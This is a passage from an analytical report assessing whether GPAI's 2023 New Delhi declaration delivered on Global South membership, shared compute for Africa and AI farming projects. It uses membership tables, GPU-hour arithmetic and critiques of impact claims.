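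Martin Tisné, founder of the public-interest initiative Current AI, worried that countries would build data centres and then barely use them because they lacked data in their own languages. Shikoh Gitau, a Kenyan technology entrepreneur, had seen something similar at the African Development Bank, which bought computers that nobody had switched on three years later. Her approach was to work out each country's need in GPU-hours and check that it had the electricity, skilled staff and data to use them before anyone bought machines. Nigeria, for example, came first in her ranking of demand but had problems with its power supply. This approach addresses Tisné's concern better than a promise of more hardware. It would also suit a sharing scheme, since a country could borrow the hours it needed without building anything.

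Before the others spoke, Garg said that India would prioritise access to compute rather than ration it, and that smaller, specialised models might ease the shortage. In his closing remarks, which Digital Watch also recorded, he called for more attention to models, talent and data, but did not respond to the point about network delay. Critics outside the summit questioned the terms on which poorer countries were taking part. *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means for the Future* (Chandrasekhar and Ávila, 2026) argued that Global South countries were still offering their resources, land and access to their populations to help AI companies grow.

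A new multilateral organisation of the kind discussed in New Delhi in 2024 emerged from China. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China says will promote international cooperation and global governance in AI. The founders included ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Brazil and Serbia, both GPAI members outside the OECD, also signed.

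## What the figures show on membership, compute and farming

GPAI has grown by 18 countries since its ministers promised in December 2023 to look for low- and middle-income members. *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* lists 46 countries and the European Union, up from 28 countries and the EU. The merger of July 2024 brought in 16 of the 18, all OECD members that had never joined GPAI, such as Austria, Switzerland, Chile and Colombia. OECD (2024) gave the new total as 44 countries, made up of the OECD's 38 members and six others already in GPAI: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Only Malta and Saudi Arabia have joined by application since then, both in February 2026.

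### Rich and poor members

The ministers' phrase "low and middle-income countries" covers three of the World Bank's four income groups. In the year to June 2026, low-income countries had a national income of $1,135 or less per person. The upper limit was $4,495 for lower-middle-income countries and $13,935 for upper-middle-income countries, and high-income countries were above that. The table sorts GPAI's member countries by the income groups that applied at each date.

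| Income group | December 2023 | After the merger, July 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 21 | 35 | 38 |
| Upper-middle | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Lower-middle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Low | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All countries | 28 | 44 | 46 |

The countries the ministers said they wanted made up a quarter of the membership in 2023 and make up about 17% now. The two lower-middle-income members, India and Senegal, joined before the declaration. Colombia and Costa Rica are the only middle-income countries to have joined since, both through the merger. The World Bank reclassified Costa Rica as a high-income country in 2025, according to the Philippine newspaper BusinessWorld. Six more countries, including Vietnam and Togo, moved up an income group in July 2026, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Who moves up and why*, but none belongs to GPAI.

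Counting Global South members gives a slightly more favourable result. In a 2023 ORF commentary, Prateek Tripathi counted Argentina, Brazil, India and Senegal but left out Mexico, which many people would include. With Mexico, the count was five of 28 countries, or 18%. Adding Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Saudi Arabia makes it nine of 46, or 20%, so the share has hardly moved. Counting countries also understates poorer countries' share of the total population of GPAI members, because India alone has more people than the 38 high-income members combined. But India was a founder, so its size doesn't show whether the ministers kept their promise.

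In paragraph 14 the ministers promised only to pursue new members, so nobody can show that they broke the promise. But it has failed in practice so far, because no low- or middle-income country has joined by application since they made it. The membership figures cannot show whether such countries applied unsuccessfully or never applied.

In July 2024, India wanted GPAI to have nearly 44 members by early the next year and 65 by February, according to Firstpost's *US, France, Canada, UK, Korea, and others back India's bid* (2024). The merger brought membership to 44 within days. GPAI needed 21 more countries to reach 65, but only two have joined since.

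### The conditions for joining

An applicant has to adhere to the OECD AI Principles, show that it has actively promoted responsible AI "grounded in human rights" at home and abroad, and be able to nominate experts in the subject. It also pays EUR 20,000 a year, and every existing member has to approve its entry. GPAI now takes applications at any time, whereas in 2023 a country that missed the annual round had to wait for the next one. GPAI may also invite applicants to meetings while it considers their applications.

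The annual fee of EUR 20,000 probably doesn't keep countries out. It is a small sum even for a poor country's government, and the officials' time will often cost more. The fees also bring in little for GPAI. If all 46 countries pay, they raise EUR 920,000 a year, which might cover some staff but not a shared bank of GPUs.

The OECD AI Principles do not explain every absence either. AIhub's *Forty two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019) reported that Peru and Romania signed up to the Principles on the day they were adopted, but neither country is on GPAI's list. Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Costa Rica, which were also outside the OECD at the time, signed that day and are now GPAI members. Peru's absence is more telling than Romania's because a Peruvian speaker at India's session in October 2023 had asked how to join.

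The requirement to nominate experts is harder to defend on India's terms, because the countries that most need help with skills and compute probably have the fewest experts to offer.

There is a good argument for keeping some requirements for membership. Under the consensus rule, each new member gains a veto, and a government that rejected the shared principles could use it to block work based on them. In February 2026, GPAI's co-chairs called for expansion "on the basis of shared values".

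In *Governance of artificial intelligence in Southeast Asia*, Keith tested whether values divide GPAI members from non-members by comparing the AI policies of two members, Australia and Singapore, with those of four non-members, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam. Keith read the documents closely and also used topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. The policies' ethical content was largely compatible, though the non-members put more emphasis on developing people's skills and the members on ethics.

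Keith concluded that GPAI could attract more Southeast Asian countries by talking more about skills and judging applicants less by their political systems. Keith also suggested admitting intergovernmental organisations besides the EU and recruiting the whole G20. Singapore is still the only Southeast Asian member, and China, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa are the four G20 countries still outside GPAI. Indonesia's and Vietnam's compatible policies weaken the claim that a difference in values kept them out, though they do not prove that either country wanted to join.

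Saudi Arabia's entry weakens it further. The OECD's principles include respect for "human rights and democratic values", and Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy. But Zawya's *Saudi Arabia becomes first Arab nation to join global AI partnership* reported that the kingdom had submitted more than 60 policies to the OECD's AI policy database, the third-highest number of any country. If members can be this flexible about a country's political system, they could be equally flexible about how many experts a poorer democracy has.

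Other critics object to the principles themselves. Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024), in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, argued that supposedly universal principles reflect the assumptions of richer countries. Openness and explainability, for instance, help only people with enough access and power to use them. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, complained that the GPAI and OECD frameworks were gaining influence without most countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America. If these critics are right, admitting more countries on condition that they accept the existing text would solve only part of the problem.

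### The 118 countries outside

In its 2024 report *Governing AI for Humanity*, a United Nations advisory body on AI checked all 193 UN member states against seven AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD AI Principles, the Bletchley Declaration and GPAI's 2022 ministerial declaration. It found that 118 countries were party to none of them. Seven were party to all: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Stewart Gloster and Bawa (2024) reproduce the chart of these results in *The Global Majority AI Agenda*.

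| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven | Countries in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 48 | 54 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 | 54 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 | 33 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 23 |
| Western Europe and others | 0 | 29 |

The sample excludes regional agreements, so an African country with a role in the African Union's AI strategy could still count as uninvolved. Its GPAI data predate the New Delhi declaration, which makes it a baseline for the promise on membership. GPAI has made no progress against that baseline, because none of its 18 new members came from the 118 countries counted as uninvolved. The new members from the OECD had already accepted the OECD AI Principles, Saudi Arabia had endorsed the G20's, and Malta belongs to the Western European group, where no country was left out.

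Some of them did sign up to China's new organisation. Only six African countries had been party to any of the seven initiatives, so at least four of the ten African founders that AsiaOne counted came from the 118. Those governments were evidently willing to join an international AI body, but we can't infer from their signatures what they will get from this one.

### How many GPUs are missing

Shikoh Gitau gave the debate about compute an unusually specific number at the AI Impact Summit. Africa needs 2.5 million GPU-hours a year for training and research, she said in Digital Watch's transcript, and has about 5% of that, or 125,000. These numbers sound large until one converts them into machines. A year has 8,760 hours, so:

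- 2,500,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 285 GPUs running all year
- 125,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 14 GPUs running all year

Africa must have more than fourteen GPUs in total. CIO Africa's *Inside Africa's push to bring the AI era home* put the first Nvidia delivery to Cassava, an African technology company, at about 3,000 GPUs in South Africa. Running continuously, they would supply 26 million GPU-hours a year, ten times Gitau's estimate of Africa's annual need. A speaker quoted in THISDAY's *Despite Infrastructure Growth, Africa Accounts for Less Than 1% of Global Compute* (2026) put Africa's share of the world's AI compute at roughly 0.2%. That is small for a continent with 18% of the world's people, but it still amounts to thousands of GPUs.

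The 5% probably began as a share of people rather than of computing time. *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power* (Tsado and Lee, 2024) analysed 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, an African network for AI specialists that Lee founded. One per cent had GPUs at their workplace and another 4% could pay for them in the cloud. The remaining 95% used ordinary laptops or Google Colab, a free service with usage limits. *Africa's AI moment* (Tsado and Miller, 2025) reported that 5% of the continent's AI innovators had reliable access to advanced compute, and put the unmet demand for training at 7 million GPU-hours over three years. Gitau's three-year total of 7.5 million is close to that, but she gives the 5% as a share of the hours.

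Even as a share of people, the figure may not hold for African researchers in general, because Zindi's members are not a random sample of them. Some members may also be learners for whom the free service is enough. But those who need more do face delays. Tsado and Lee wrote that a developer in a G7 country might adjust a model every 30 minutes during training, while an African counterpart could wait up to six days.

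The estimate of need is also best read as a minimum, because it covers training and research but not running finished models for millions of users. It also leaves out idle time. If the GPUs were in use only half the time, 570 would be needed instead of 285. Gitau's other figures imply a far larger need. She suggested that Kenya might need a 200-megawatt facility and Burundi a 50-megawatt one. A high-end GPU with its share of the server and cooling draws very roughly 1.5 kilowatts, so 50 megawatts would run more than 30,000 of them. The 2.5 million GPU-hours and the megawatt figures cannot both describe the same need. The GPU-hours may reflect what laboratories need today, while the megawatts may reflect what an economy that uses AI everywhere would need.

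Speakers at the same session described a target of more than 38,000 GPUs for India's public pool. At that size, the pool could supply Gitau's whole estimate of 2.5 million GPU-hours in less than three days, using under 1% of its yearly capacity. India did not have this option when the ministers met in 2023, before its national AI programme began. By 2026, a shortage of chips was no longer a good explanation for the lack of a sharing scheme.

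The cost of GPU-hours is also a weak explanation. At an illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour, Africa's yearly need would cost $5 million. Gitau said the UN Development Programme in Italy had told her it could donate 1.5 million hours, which would cover 60% of one year's need. Consultancy.africa's *Infrastructure and investment gap a major hurdle to Africa's AI revolution* (2026) reported an estimate by the advisory firm Axum that Africa needs $2.5 billion of investment by 2030. That would pay for an industry, whereas India's proposal in GPAI was about access for research and innovation.

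Getting the hours to people who can use them is harder. Tsado and Lee found that African users of donated cloud credits often had to wait until customers elsewhere were idle, and that leading researchers used up their credits in a few months. They calculated that $1 million would support ten startups for two years if spent on cloud credits, or 15 startups for at least five years, with twice the daily use, if spent on GPUs in Africa. They want donors to invest in local GPUs, but their comparison depends on keeping the machines busy.

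Tsado and Miller reported that many African data centres had underused racks while local developers lacked affordable GPUs. Science for Africa Foundation (2026) concluded that hardware scarcity was not the only constraint, and pointed to weaknesses in software, energy supply, procurement, funding and skills. Suitable data can also be lacking. Anthony and colleagues describe how Tanzania's government wanted AI to help set priorities for road repairs, but the available systems had been trained on smooth American and European roads. More than 95% of Tanzania's roads are partly paved dirt roads, so the government and its research partners had to label a new set of images by hand.

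Small sharing schemes can still work. Tunisia's leading incubator split one Nvidia system among eight startups, which then attracted new investment, according to Tsado and Miller. The case has no comparison group, and investors might have backed the same startups anyway, but it does show that eight users can share a machine when someone local manages it.

Better measurements of compute are only starting to appear. Manouan (2026) built an interactive map of AI-ready computing systems in Africa, the first open-source attempt to bring these data together. Hung, Adan and colleagues (2026), in *Financing Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, counted 46 African AI infrastructure projects worth $12.7 billion between 2019 and 2025. That total does not show how many GPU-hours a university can get, and announced projects may be delayed or scaled back. GPAI's planned live data on compute would be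 more useful if they covered access and price as well as capacity.

None of these GPUs can be attributed to the 2023 declaration. India's pool came from a national programme, Cassava's chips came from a commercial deal, and a UN agency offered the donated hours. Senegal, the only African member of GPAI, opened its national data centre in 2021, two years before the declaration.

### What the farming results can prove

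Unlike the other figures, the farming figures cited at GPAI meetings describe projects that already existed. One is a 30% cut in fertiliser use in a Colombian project. The other is the number of farmers reached by CottonAce, an app from the Indian non-profit Wadhwani AI, which was about 116,000. A cotton grower photographs the insects caught in a trap, and the app counts them and advises whether to spray.

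The CottonAce figure measures distribution. India has around six million cotton farmers, so the app had reached about 2% of them, which is respectable for a non-profit. But the figure could include farmers who opened the app only once, and it does not measure how many followed the advice or whether they sprayed less or earned more.

The Colombian figure at least concerns an outcome, but using less fertiliser is an improvement only if harvests don't shrink. The figure also needs a comparison with similar farms outside the project, because fertiliser prices rose steeply in 2021 and 2022 and many farmers cut back without using AI. The same caution applies to a claim repeated by Anthony and colleagues that image-recognition tools for spotting pests had "reportedly" saved Tanzanian smallholders $100 million.

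Controlled studies of farm advice sent by mobile phone, a simpler technology, give a sense of what to expect from AI. *Realizing the potential of digital development* (2019), by the economists Raissa Fabregas, Michael Kremer and Frank Schilbach, pooled this research and found that the advice raised yields by about 4% on average in sub-Saharan Africa and India. The gain is useful because messages cost so little, but it is far smaller than projects tend to advertise. AI could do better by tailoring advice to a particular field or pest. To find out, researchers would have to assign farmers at random to an AI tool or ordinary phone advice and compare their harvests and costs.

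The declaration deserves no credit for CottonAce, which farmers were using before the ministers met. The Colombian result is also hard to credit to the declaration, since Colombia was not a GPAI member at the time and joined only through the merger. By making farming a priority, the ministers gave such projects an audience in other countries. Crediting GPAI with more would require evidence of a farmer using a tool because another member's government heard about it through GPAI.
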